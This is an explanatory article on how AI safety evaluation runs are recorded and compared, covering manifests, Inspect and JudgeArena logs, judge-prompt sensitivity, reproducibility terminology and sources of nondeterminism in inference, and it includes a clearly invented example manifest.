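# Keeping, describing and comparing AI safety evaluation runs: run records, manifests and mappings between benchmark categories

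## What an evaluation run is and why its record matters

AI safety evaluation tests language models, and software agents built on them, for unsafe behaviour such as helping a user plan a crime. Developers, universities and government institutes do much of this testing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method. A run is one execution of such a test with a given model, test cases, settings and scoring method. Its result is usually published as a single percentage. Whether anyone can check or repeat that result depends on the run record, which is everything the testers stored about the run. It depends in particular on the manifest, the part of the record that lists the model, data, code, settings and scorer used. Comparing benchmarks also requires a crosswalk, a table that shows how the categories of harm in one system relate to those in another.

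### The parts of a run

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes a simple test whose cases came from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Each request is an item; in a benchmark for agents, an item may be a whole task. HarmBench's authors sorted the items into seven harm categories, or classes of unsafe content or behaviour. Copyright has 100 items, cybercrime 67, and chemical and biological harm 56. The rest fall under illegal acts, misinformation, harassment and a general class. The category that a benchmark's authors gave an item is its native label.

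The harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. It places each item in a prompt template, the fixed wording around the request, and passes the result to the model with a set of sampling settings. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. When the temperature setting is 0, the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. Zhang collected one response per item from each of six models at temperature 0. A different temperature could have changed some of the responses from refusal to compliance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

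HarmBench requests need no tools, but an agent may have a browser or a mail account. The agent's output is a trajectory, the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The tools and the simulated services behind them are therefore as much a part of the set-up as the prompt. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses "harness" differently, to mean the agent's own software, which is what the benchmark tests. Each released run includes the revision of the test case and of that software, the model identifier, the inference settings and the verdict, so that others can recompute the published tables from the archived trajectories.

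Zhang scored the responses with a judge, a language model that evaluates another model's outputs. The judge (Claude Sonnet 4-6) read each response together with written instructions and returned a verdict of harmful or not harmful, with a short reason. The unsafe-response rate is the share of items on which the judge marks the model's output as harmful. For n items, the rate is (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n, where h_i is 1 if the judge marks output i as harmful and 0 otherwise.

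Both h and n depend on decisions about what to count. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of judging such an output: by the final answer alone, by the reasoning and the answer separately (unsafe if either is), or by the complete text in one call. The choice can affect h because a model can give dangerous help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. One of the models they tested gave a recorded final answer to only 145 of 200 requests, and 16 of those answers were unsafe, so the unsafe rate is 11.0% if n is the number of answers and 8.0% if it is the number of requests. Evaluators also have to decide how to count failed judgments. Zhang left out the 4.6% of judgments that the software could not parse, whereas a script that Latif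 and colleagues used for re-judging counted a failed call as safe, which could make a model look safer than it is.

The judge's prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Zhang wrote twelve versions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same stored responses. The unsafe-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that shared their structure and framing and differed only in surface wording produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels for comparison and cannot say which version is right, but a record that names the judge model and omits its prompt leaves out something that can more than double a score.

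An average also doesn't show where the unsafe responses are. In Zhang's experiment, the copyright items were by far the most sensitive to the judge prompt, with a swing of 39.6 points, while the harassment items had no swing. Since copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, it alone could move the overall rate by nearly ten points. Only item-level data (the input, output and score of each item) reveal this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, points out that every benchmark run generates such data and that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average.

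### LLaMA 65B and its two scores

The best-known case of a score depending on its set-up concerns knowledge, not safety, and is instructive because no judge was involved. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options and one correct answer. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking maintained by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the results of three programs that ran MMLU on the same models: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM harness, and the harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

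| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly. The EleutherAI harness omitted the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the highest, even if some other token is more probable. HELM has the model generate text and gives the point only if that text is the right letter. The EleutherAI harness, at the time, computed the probability of each full answer, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so a long answer tends to get a lower sum than a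 short one unless the program divides by length.

No single conversion factor can reconcile the scores from the three programs. Compared with HELM, the EleutherAI harness scored LLaMA 65B 14.9 points lower and GPT-NeoX-20B 7.7 points higher. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs ranked it below. Writing "EleutherAI harness" beside the score would not have been enough, because its maintainers soon changed their MMLU code to match the original, and the same name then referred to a different measurement. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), who run a shared format and public store for evaluation results, keep both LLaMA scores as valid records and use the metadata to explain the gap. That seems right, because each number correctly reports the result of a different procedure.

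Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) retested the major models with the same five worked examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. It published every raw prompt and prediction and compared its scores with those the developers had reported.

Hugging Face ended its account with the identifiers of the code it had run, e47e01b for the EleutherAI harness and cab5d89 for HELM. These are shortened hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character gives a different one. For a sound function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Anyone who has the string from a trusted source can therefore check whether a copy matches the original by computing the copy's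 hash and comparing the two. The string does not show what the file contains or whether its contents are true.

Hashes can identify data as well as code. The format of Batzner and colleagues can store a hash of each item's input and reference answer, which lets an analyst match items between two sources that number them differently.

### Four activities under one name

"Reproducibility" can refer to at least four activities, and each makes its own demands on the record.

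| Activity | Does a model under test run again? | What the testers must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run with the same set-up | Yes | The model's weights or exact version, the items, the harness code and the software and hardware under it, all settings, the judge and its prompt |
| Rebuilding a run from its description | Yes, with newly written code | Every choice that can move the score, in words: template, sampling settings, scoring rule, treatment of missing answers |
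| Testing the same claim with a different set-up | Yes, with other items, another harness or another judge | The claim in exact terms: which models, which kind of request, what counts as unsafe, how large a difference |
| Re-analysing stored outputs | No | The input and output of every item, and the old scores for comparison |

The usual terms do little to distinguish these. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) collects more than a dozen definitions, some of which contradict each other. For one author, reproducibility requires changing the experiment and replicability requires leaving it unchanged, while the US National Academies use "replicability" for consistent results across separate studies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, had to swap its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated",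 as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Since May 2020, "reproduced" has meant that another team got the result with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" that another team got it with materials it developed independently. On older badges the meanings are reversed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also uses "repeatability" to mean that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Describing what somebody did is safer than using any of these terms.

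Repeating an evaluation run can reveal variation that re-analysing its saved outputs cannot. Latif and colleagues twice put the same 200 requests to the same stored models, one of which they had tuned for safety with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. In one execution, the tuned model's unsafe-response rate was 3.0 points above that of the untuned original. In the other, it was 5.5 points below. They then had the judge score the saved outputs of the second execution five more times, and the five verdicts were unanimous in 98.67% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent when scoring fixed text, but the models' text had changed between executions. An analyst with only the second set of outputs could have re-scored it many times and confidently concluded that tuning had improved safety, which the other execution does not support.

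Rebuilding an evaluation from a written description is the least reliable way to reproduce its score. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) ranks experiments by what the researchers shared (text only, text with code, text with data, or all three) and places text alone last. "LLaMA 65B on MMLU" was a description of this kind, and three competent teams could build three different tests from it. However, rerunning shared code repeats any errors in it, so agreement between independently built tests is better evidence that a finding holds generally.

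The same applies to testing a claim with a different set-up, which should not be expected to reproduce the original number. Gundersen separates an experiment's outcome (in a safety run, the model's responses), the analysis (the rates) and the interpretation (the conclusion), and a second experiment may agree with the first on the interpretation alone. Latif and colleagues compared two released versions of the model OLMo 3, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version gave unsafe responses 7.6% of the time on the benchmark SORRY-Bench and 15.3% on AILuminate, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the other version. The rates roughly doubled or more from SORRY-Bench to AILuminate, but the reasoning version did worse on both. One team ran both tests with the same judge, so the two results are less independent than results from separate laboratories would be.

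Re-analysis takes the least effort of the four, provided that the outputs still exist. For *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of safety in Bengali, a second judge rescored all 15,822 stored responses. It put the overall rate of successful attacks at 50.0%, compared with the first judge's 53.6%, and ranked the models almost identically. The label files that Latif and colleagues kept for their main experiment do not allow such rescoring, because they contain each prompt's identifier and the judge's verdicts but not the text of prompts or responses. They can still be used to recompute every average and its uncertainty.

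### Why safety results raise the stakes

A wrong MMLU score misleads people about which model knows more, whereas safety scores are used when deciding whether to release a model at all. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note that people use evaluation results in deployment decisions and regulatory assessments, and that those least equipped to interpret the results often have to do so. They also found that most public results lack at least one setting needed to repeat them.

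Suppose a company had promised to release only models with an unsafe-response rate under 20% on HarmBench. By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the twelve judge prompts and fail with the other nine. An official who read "17.8%" in a release document could not tell that the result depended on the judge prompt, and a developer who wanted a favourable figure could find one without lying. If the document included the full text of the judge prompt, the official could at least ask why the company chose it.

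Such a reader often cannot rerun the test, because doing so requires money and access to the model, which only the developer may have before release. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their store would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, on assumptions they regard as conservative. Re-analysing stored responses does not require access to the model and avoids most of that cost. A regulator who receives the responses can check the scoring by having another judge score them or by reading a few hundred, though this does not show whether the model would respond the same way again.

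## What a run record contains

A regulator who receives ten thousand stored responses needs identifiers to tell which run each response came from, and a manifest to tell how the testers produced it. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes both into a log file for every evaluation. It is a good example because its log format is public and detailed.

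### Identifiers

In Inspect, a benchmark written as code is called a task, an item is a sample, and one repeat of an item is an epoch. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the log format, lists identifiers at several levels.

| Level | Field | What has the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | `eval_set_id` | All runs in one planned batch, such as five benchmarks on three models |
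| Command | `run_id` | All tasks that one command starts |
| Run | `eval_id` | One execution of one task with one model |
| Task | `task_id` | A task and any later retries of it |
| Item | `id` | The same test case in every run |
| Repeat | `epoch` | The first, second or third attempt at each item |
| Single output | `uuid` | One attempt at one item in one run |

In Inspect, the `eval_id` field identifies one execution of one test. The name `run_id` is misleading, because a single command can start several tasks and Inspect writes a separate log for each.

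A hundred items with three repeats each give 300 outputs, and an analyst who treated them as 300 different items would overstate the precision of the result. Within one log, the item's `id` and the `epoch` together identify an output. Once an analyst merges several logs, many outputs share the same pair, and only the `uuid` distinguishes them.

A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number that software usually generates at random. Two UUIDs are so unlikely to match that thousands of machines can assign them without coordination. Because a UUID contains no information about the run, some systems instead use a fingerprint, which is a hash of the run's configuration. The same model, data and settings always give the same fingerprint, so software can detect duplicate runs and reuse old outputs instead of generating new ones.

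A run's fingerprint, H(c), covers only the recorded settings, c, but the outputs also depend on the unrecorded settings, u. Two runs with the same c and a different u therefore get the same fingerprint, and a database that uses the fingerprint as a key will treat them as one run. Many settings often go unrecorded. In the public store of Batzner and colleagues, over 98% of result rows lack the platform that served the model or mark it as unknown. Averaged over the store's 31 source formats, only 23% of rows give the temperature.

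Batzner and colleagues reran some public HELM tests. On one reasoning test, the official outputs of the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the local outputs contained text and had low scores above zero. The fault lay in how the model was served, which the test's recipe does not cover. A database that merged the two runs might have kept only the empty one. For this reason, Batzner and colleagues give every run a UUID and let analysts decide which runs are duplicates. This makes more work for analysts, but they can change their decisions later because no run has been discarded.

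Two equivalent runs can also get different fingerprints if the hash covers a setting that does not affect the outputs, such as the log folder. Giving each run a random identifier and hashing the prompt, data and code separately avoids both errors. An analyst can then see that two runs used the same prompt but different data, which a single fingerprint would not show.

An item should have the same identifier in every run. If a dataset has no item identifiers, Inspect numbers the items in order. UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that this fails when somebody shuffles the dataset. Item 17 in one run may then be item 203 in the next, and an item-by-item comparison would pair unrelated requests. Inspect detects a shuffle done with its own function, but not one done any other way.

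The order of test items can change even if no one shuffles them. In one of the HELM tests that Batzner and colleagues reran, the model has to judge whether two shop listings describe the same product. They used the official recipe, but it selected different listings because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. They had matched items by content hash, and no hash appeared in both the original run and the rerun, which showed that the scores were not comparable. Matching by position would have produced a plausible but meaningless percentage of agreement.

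Content hashes also have a weakness, because adding a single space to the text changes the hash. It is safer to hash the item's original text, before the harness puts it into a template, and to record the publisher's identifier with the hash.

### The layout of an Inspect log

An Inspect log consists of a header and the samples. The header contains these parts:

- `version`: the version of the file format
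- `status`: started, success, cancelled or error
- `eval`: the identifiers and most of the configuration
- `plan`: the steps that produced each answer, with their parameters
- `results`: the aggregate scores and the number of completed samples
- `stats`: start and end times and the number of tokens used

If an error stopped the run, the header also includes the error message. Each sample contains the input, the reference answer, the whole conversation, the output, the scores, and any error or limit that ended the attempt. Logs can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect can read the header alone. The header is close to what most people would call a manifest, with the results added.

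UK AISI tells users to check a log's `status` before analysing it. A run that stopped before finishing also leaves a log, and the average of its completed items can look like a normal score.

The log shows the conversation as the harness recorded it, which may differ from what the harness sent to the provider. Checking this requires the raw request. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed, which saves space and is enough to catch a systematic mistake. An option makes Inspect keep them all, which seems worth the extra storage for a safety run whose result might be disputed.

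### The manifest, layer by layer

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book on measuring and serving language models, divides a manifest into four layers. Identity covers the model and the data, substrate covers the software and hardware, execution path covers the settings the software used to compute the outputs, and evaluation covers how the outputs were scored.

Changing a single setting can greatly change a score. In one of the book's experiments, Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08% with a maximum of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with a maximum of 1,024. In a safety test, too low a limit could make a model look safe, because the judge would see only the polite opening of a dangerous answer.

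**Model.** Inspect's `model` field contains a name such as "openai/gpt-4", and neighbouring fields contain any special server address and model-specific options. For a model with downloadable weights, Verma also asks for the exact revision of the weights and of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and for a hash of the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's.

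When a model runs on a provider's servers, testers depend on what the provider reports, and the model that answers may not be exactly the one they requested. Batzner and colleagues' software for converting Inspect logs can replace the name "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", because the individual outputs include the more precise name. Inspect also records, for each item, whether a fallback model answered. If the log's header and its item records disagree about which model answered, the item records are better evidence.

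**Provider or engine.** An inference engine is the program that runs a model's weights. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which switching engines, with the same weights, prompts and hardware, changed the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) by 8.9 points. That is more than the difference between many pairs of models. Among the surveyed papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. A manifest also needs the engine's version and the numerical precision of the weights, because engines can run a compressed copy of a model under the original name.

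Inspect's dataset entry records the dataset's name, location, number of items and item identifiers, and whether the items were shuffled. It has no field for a revision or a hash. This matters little while the samples are available, because they contain every input in full. But if a developer publishes only the header, readers cannot tell which version of the benchmark was used.

**Prompts, scaffold and sampling.** Inspect uses components called solvers to turn an item into an answer. One solver may add a system message (standing instructions to the model), and another may call the model once. A third may run an agent scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, feeds the results back to it and controls when it stops. The `plan` lists the solvers in order with their parameters and usually contains the prompt templates. Temperature and other sampling settings are in a separate entry.

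**Limits.** Inspect can limit each item by messages, tokens, turns, clock time, working time or cost in dollars. These limits affect safety scores because an agent that would have completed a harmful task on its sixtieth turn will not complete it if the limit is fifty. The entry for each item therefore records which limit, if any, stopped the attempt. The log also stores the approval policy for tool calls. An approver that blocks dangerous calls can lower the unsafe-response rate without any change in the model.

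If someone changes a limit during a run, Inspect keeps the original configuration and adds the change to a list called `config_updates`, with the time, the person and the reason. A function applies the changes in order and returns the final configuration. Each item also has its own copy of the main limits, since items run before and after a change may have had different ones.

**Sandbox.** Agents often run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents them from damaging anything outside it. The log stores the sandbox's type and configuration file and, for each item, the file names and set-up script. If the sandbox is a container (a packaged operating environment), its hash identifies it better than its name.

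**Judge.** A judge is a model, so its record needs the same fields as the tested model's, plus the judge's prompt. Inspect stores the scorers and their arguments, and its `model_roles` field can hold the grader model's full configuration. Whether the header includes the judge's prompt depends on how the scorer was programmed. Batzner and colleagues' converter can extract the prompt template only if the scorer exposes it as a parameter. Testers should check before they start that the prompt will be recorded, because changing the judge prompt moved DeepSeek V3's score so much in Zhang's experiment.

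**Code, packages and hardware.** Programmers usually keep code in Git, which names each saved state, or commit, with a hash. Inspect stores the commit and a field called `dirty`, which is true if the folder also contained uncommitted changes. In that case the commit no longer identifies the code that ran, so a careful tester either commits the changes and starts again or saves a copy of them. The log also lists package versions. It has no dedicated field for hardware, but testers can record it in the free-form `metadata`. Verma asks for the type and number of graphics processors, the driver version and the container's hash, none of which testers can know for a hosted model.

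**Times.** An Inspect run record includes the start and end times of the run and of each item. These can be important for hosted models, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. If two runs under the same name give different scores, their dates may be the only clue to the cause.

### Defaults and moving names

Most users set only a few options and leave the rest at their defaults. A record of only the options they typed would be misleading later, because the maintainers of a harness can change a default in any release. EleutherAI's change to its MMLU code similarly altered what an unchanged command did. Inspect therefore stores a task's arguments twice, with what the user typed in `task_args_passed` and every value that applied, including defaults, in `task_args`. It does the same for solvers. Someone repeating the run needs the full list, while the shorter one shows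 which settings the user chose deliberately.

A harness can fill in only the defaults it sets itself. If it sends no temperature, the provider applies one, and the tester may never learn the value. The accurate entry is then "unknown". Batzner and colleagues' format marks such gaps explicitly, because readers could not tell a guessed value from a recorded one.

Names that can refer to different versions over time cause a similar problem. In Git, "main" is usually the name of a branch and refers to its newest commit. "Latest" does the same for containers, and providers offer model names that always lead to the current version. A manifest that gives the model's revision as "main" is correct on the day of the run but may be wrong a week later, after the developer has uploaded a corrected chat template, and nothing in the manifest will show the change. A commit hash avoids this problem because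 it always refers to the same commit.

Recording a model's exact version does not keep the model available. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that several well-known benchmarks relied on GPT-4o as their judge and that OpenAI is retiring it. After that, readers will be able to identify the judge from a precise version name but not use it.

### JudgeArena's manifest

JudgeArena is a harness for tests in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same instruction. It writes a manifest for each run. Lushtaku and colleagues print a shortened manifest from a real run, which compared two models on 30 instructions from the benchmark AlpacaEval and took 325.7 seconds. The manifest contains the exact command, the resolved settings, the Python version, package versions, the Git branch and commit, and a list of the output files with their sizes.

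A reader can work out how the software treated missing results from the recorded numbers, even if nobody wrote the rule down. The first model won 3 comparisons, lost 23 and tied 2, and 2 results were missing. The manifest gives a win rate of 0.143, which is (3 + 1) / 28 if a tie counts as half a win, so the software left out the missing results. If it had counted them as losses, the rate would have been 4 / 30, or 0.133.

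JudgeArena can also record how often answers hit a length limit. Of 33,656 answers from eight models, 6.5% ended exactly at the output limit, but for the smallest EuroLLM model 24.1% did. Verma's mathematics experiment suggests treating that model's scores with caution.

JudgeArena relies more on hashes than Inspect does. It hashes the judge's system prompt and prompt template, so readers can tell whether either has changed. The Git entry in its manifest has no equivalent of Inspect's `dirty` field, but the prompt hashes partly make up for this because an uncommitted edit to the judge prompt still changes its hash. Readers still need the prompt's text to assess it.

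JudgeArena's data hash covers the index numbers of the instructions and ignores their order, so two runs with the same hash used the same index numbers but not necessarily the same texts. If the publisher corrected instruction 12 between the runs, the hash would stay the same, whereas a hash of the texts would change.

The manifest described by Lushtaku and colleagues records the commit, packages, settings, command and prompt hashes. This is enough to repeat the procedure but does not guarantee the same outputs, so their claim that it is enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully is too strong. The printed example names the models but not their revisions, and the manifest does not describe the hardware. Many of their own judgments also came from models on a hosted service, where users cannot establish exactly what software is running.

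### From the record back to a run

Inspect can start a new run from the log of an earlier one. The command `inspect log export-config old.eval > run.yaml` writes a configuration file from the log, and `inspect eval --run-config run.yaml` starts a run from that file. According to UK AISI, the file contains the task, model, model roles, generation settings, solver and evaluation settings. UK AISI's reference page *inspect log* describes the purpose as reproducing the earlier run.

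The export saves testers from copying dozens of values by hand, where it is easy to make mistakes. Its listed contents don't include the package versions or the code commit, so a tester on another machine has to find these in the log's header and install them first. If the old log has `dirty` set to true, installing the recorded commit may still not recover the code that was run.

Verma distinguishes a manifest from a replay bundle. A manifest lets others audit a run and repeat it under the same stated conditions. A replay bundle is for reproducing the output character for character. It adds to the manifest the prompts and outputs, an image of the whole software environment, the states of the random-number generators and a trace of how the engine grouped and ordered its requests. The bundle includes the trace because some variation remains even when all the usual settings match.

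An Inspect log contains the prompts and outputs but no trace of the inference engine's work. Nobody outside the provider could collect such a trace for a hosted model, so most safety testers can only repeat the run approximately or re-analyse the old outputs. A full replay bundle makes most sense for a laboratory that runs open-weight models on its own machines and has to explain an odd result.

Verma recommends creating the manifest before the run starts and adding hashes of the output files at the end. A manifest written afterwards from memory may omit the setting that changed the score. The book also proposes automatic checks in continuous integration, a service that tests code and files whenever somebody submits them. The check should fail if a required field is empty, if a revision is a name whose target can change, such as "main", if a hash matches no file, or if the scorer's version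 is missing. These rules are sensible and easy to program, but the book supplies no software for them.

Batzner and colleagues instead accept partial records, because a strict rule would exclude most published results. A laboratory can require complete manifests for its own new runs, when filling in a field takes almost no effort, but someone collecting other people's old results has to take what exists. Strict rules also tempt people to enter "unknown" in every required field, which passes a simple check without adding any information.

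### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

No automatic check can detect a missing field that the manifest's designers never thought of. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

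Both harnesses used the same items. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation grows too long, the Provider Adapter uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a shorter version.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
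|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, as 62.7% came from the highest setting and 99.9% from the third highest. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 points at "high". The effort setting also matters more under the Standard harness, where scores vary by 45 points, than under the Provider Adapter, where they vary by about 3. A manifest that listed only the benchmark, model and reasoning effort would omit the harness, which is the most important setting.

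OpenAI had identified the same two features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI also measured the limit in tokens instead of characters. The company considers this nearly equivalent for these games because most of the text is grids in which one character is one token. In ordinary prose, 175,000 tokens would be several times as much text as 175,000 characters.

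OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings under which customers use its models. The argument is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what a product can do, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and will publish both results with the labels readers need. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread in the press set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

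Safety tests for agents, like the ability benchmark ARC-AGI-3, run over many turns. An agent that loses its plan after each step will probably fail at a long harmful task, and a tester could mistake that failure for restraint. The manifest should therefore record what the agent retains between turns and what happens when its context is full.

### An invented manifest

The following manifest describes an imaginary safety run. In this run, an agent with office tools received each of 150 harmful tasks twice. The names are invented and the hashes are shortened.

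```yaml
ids:
  evaluation_set: 5e0c71
  run: b7d29f                    # random, new for each execution
model:
  name: example-org/helper-8b
  revision: 4f1a9c               # commit of the weights, not "main"
  chat_template_sha256: 77be02
  engine: vllm 0.11.0
  precision: bf16
data:
  benchmark: office-harm
  revision: 91d3e8
  items: 150
  repeats: 2
  item_texts_sha256: c08a5d      # covers the texts, not the numbering
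generation:
  temperature: 0.7               # a default, but written out
  max_new_tokens: 4096
  seed: 11
agent:
  scaffold: simple-loop 1.4.2
  earlier_reasoning: retained    # the ARC-AGI-3 setting
  when_context_full: summarise
  turn_limit: 40
  tool_approval: none            # "none" is an answer, a blank is not
  sandbox_image: sha256:e61b40   # not the tag "latest"
judge:
  requested: example-judge
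  answered: example-judge-2026-08-14
  prompt_file: judge_prompt.txt  # the text itself
  prompt_sha256: 2ad94c
  temperature: 0
  input: whole trajectory
  unreadable_verdicts: left out of the rate
code:
  commit: d83f60
  uncommitted_changes: false
  packages: requirements.lock
hardware: 1 x H100 80 GB, driver 550.90.07
started_utc: 2026-09-21T08:14
ended_utc: 2026-09-21T11:52
counts:
  planned: 300
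  judged: 296
  unsafe: 37
  stopped_by_turn_limit: 9
files:
  trajectories.jsonl: sha256:f3170b
```

The unsafe-response rate is 37 / 296, or 12.5%. The manifest also gives the number of planned attempts, so a reader can work out how much the four missing verdicts could change the rate. Over all 300 attempts, it would be 12.3% if those four were safe and 13.7% if they were unsafe. The nine attempts that reached the turn limit are a larger source of uncertainty, because some of those agents may have been close to finishing a harmful task. A reader would have to open the trajectories to find out.

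The judge will be the hardest part of this run to reproduce later. Anyone with a copy of revision 4f1a9c can run the tested model for years, but the judge exists only on its provider's servers. Once the provider withdraws the August version, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly, although another judge could score the stored trajectories with the same prompt.

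## How closely a recorded run can be repeated

A tester who has every file and version named in a manifest may still get different outputs from a second run. The most obvious reason, at any temperature above 0, is that tokens are sampled at random, and one different token changes the text the model continues from. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, lets a tester repeat the same random draws. But the draws select the same tokens only if the model also computes the same probabilities, and these can differ slightly between runs. The differences matter even at temperature 0, because when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order.

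### Rounding and batches

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model computes many long sums for every token, and the software often splits a sum into parts so that a graphics processor (GPU) can work on them at the same time.

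Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that results vary in ordinary inference because the batch varies. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. A busy server forms larger batches, and the engine may split the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. A tester's results can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation had been that the parts of a sum finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this doesn't happen in ordinary inference. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

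The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Changes in a model's wording often leave its score unchanged. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Verma distinguishes identical text, stable results on each task and stable averages, and of these the server came closest to repeating the average. Safety verdicts may be less steady than mathematics answers. *The Instability of Safety*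 found a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, about three times the share of answers that changed in *Detent*, although the two studies used different models and methods.

### Hardware and engines

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much hardware affects results by running four models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With the common number format BF16, which keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. With FP32, which keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation was zero.

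AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Reasoning models were generally less stable than the others because they write thousands of tokens, over which an early difference can grow. At one point where two answers diverged, the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

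Changing the inference engine can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU type constant, set the temperature to 0 and processed one request at a time. A distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama.

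Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker even when the researchers had set it to use their prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised repeated words, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. These faults are easy to correct once known, but rounding differences remain. Pape and colleagues found no single numerical optimisation that always raised or lowered scores.

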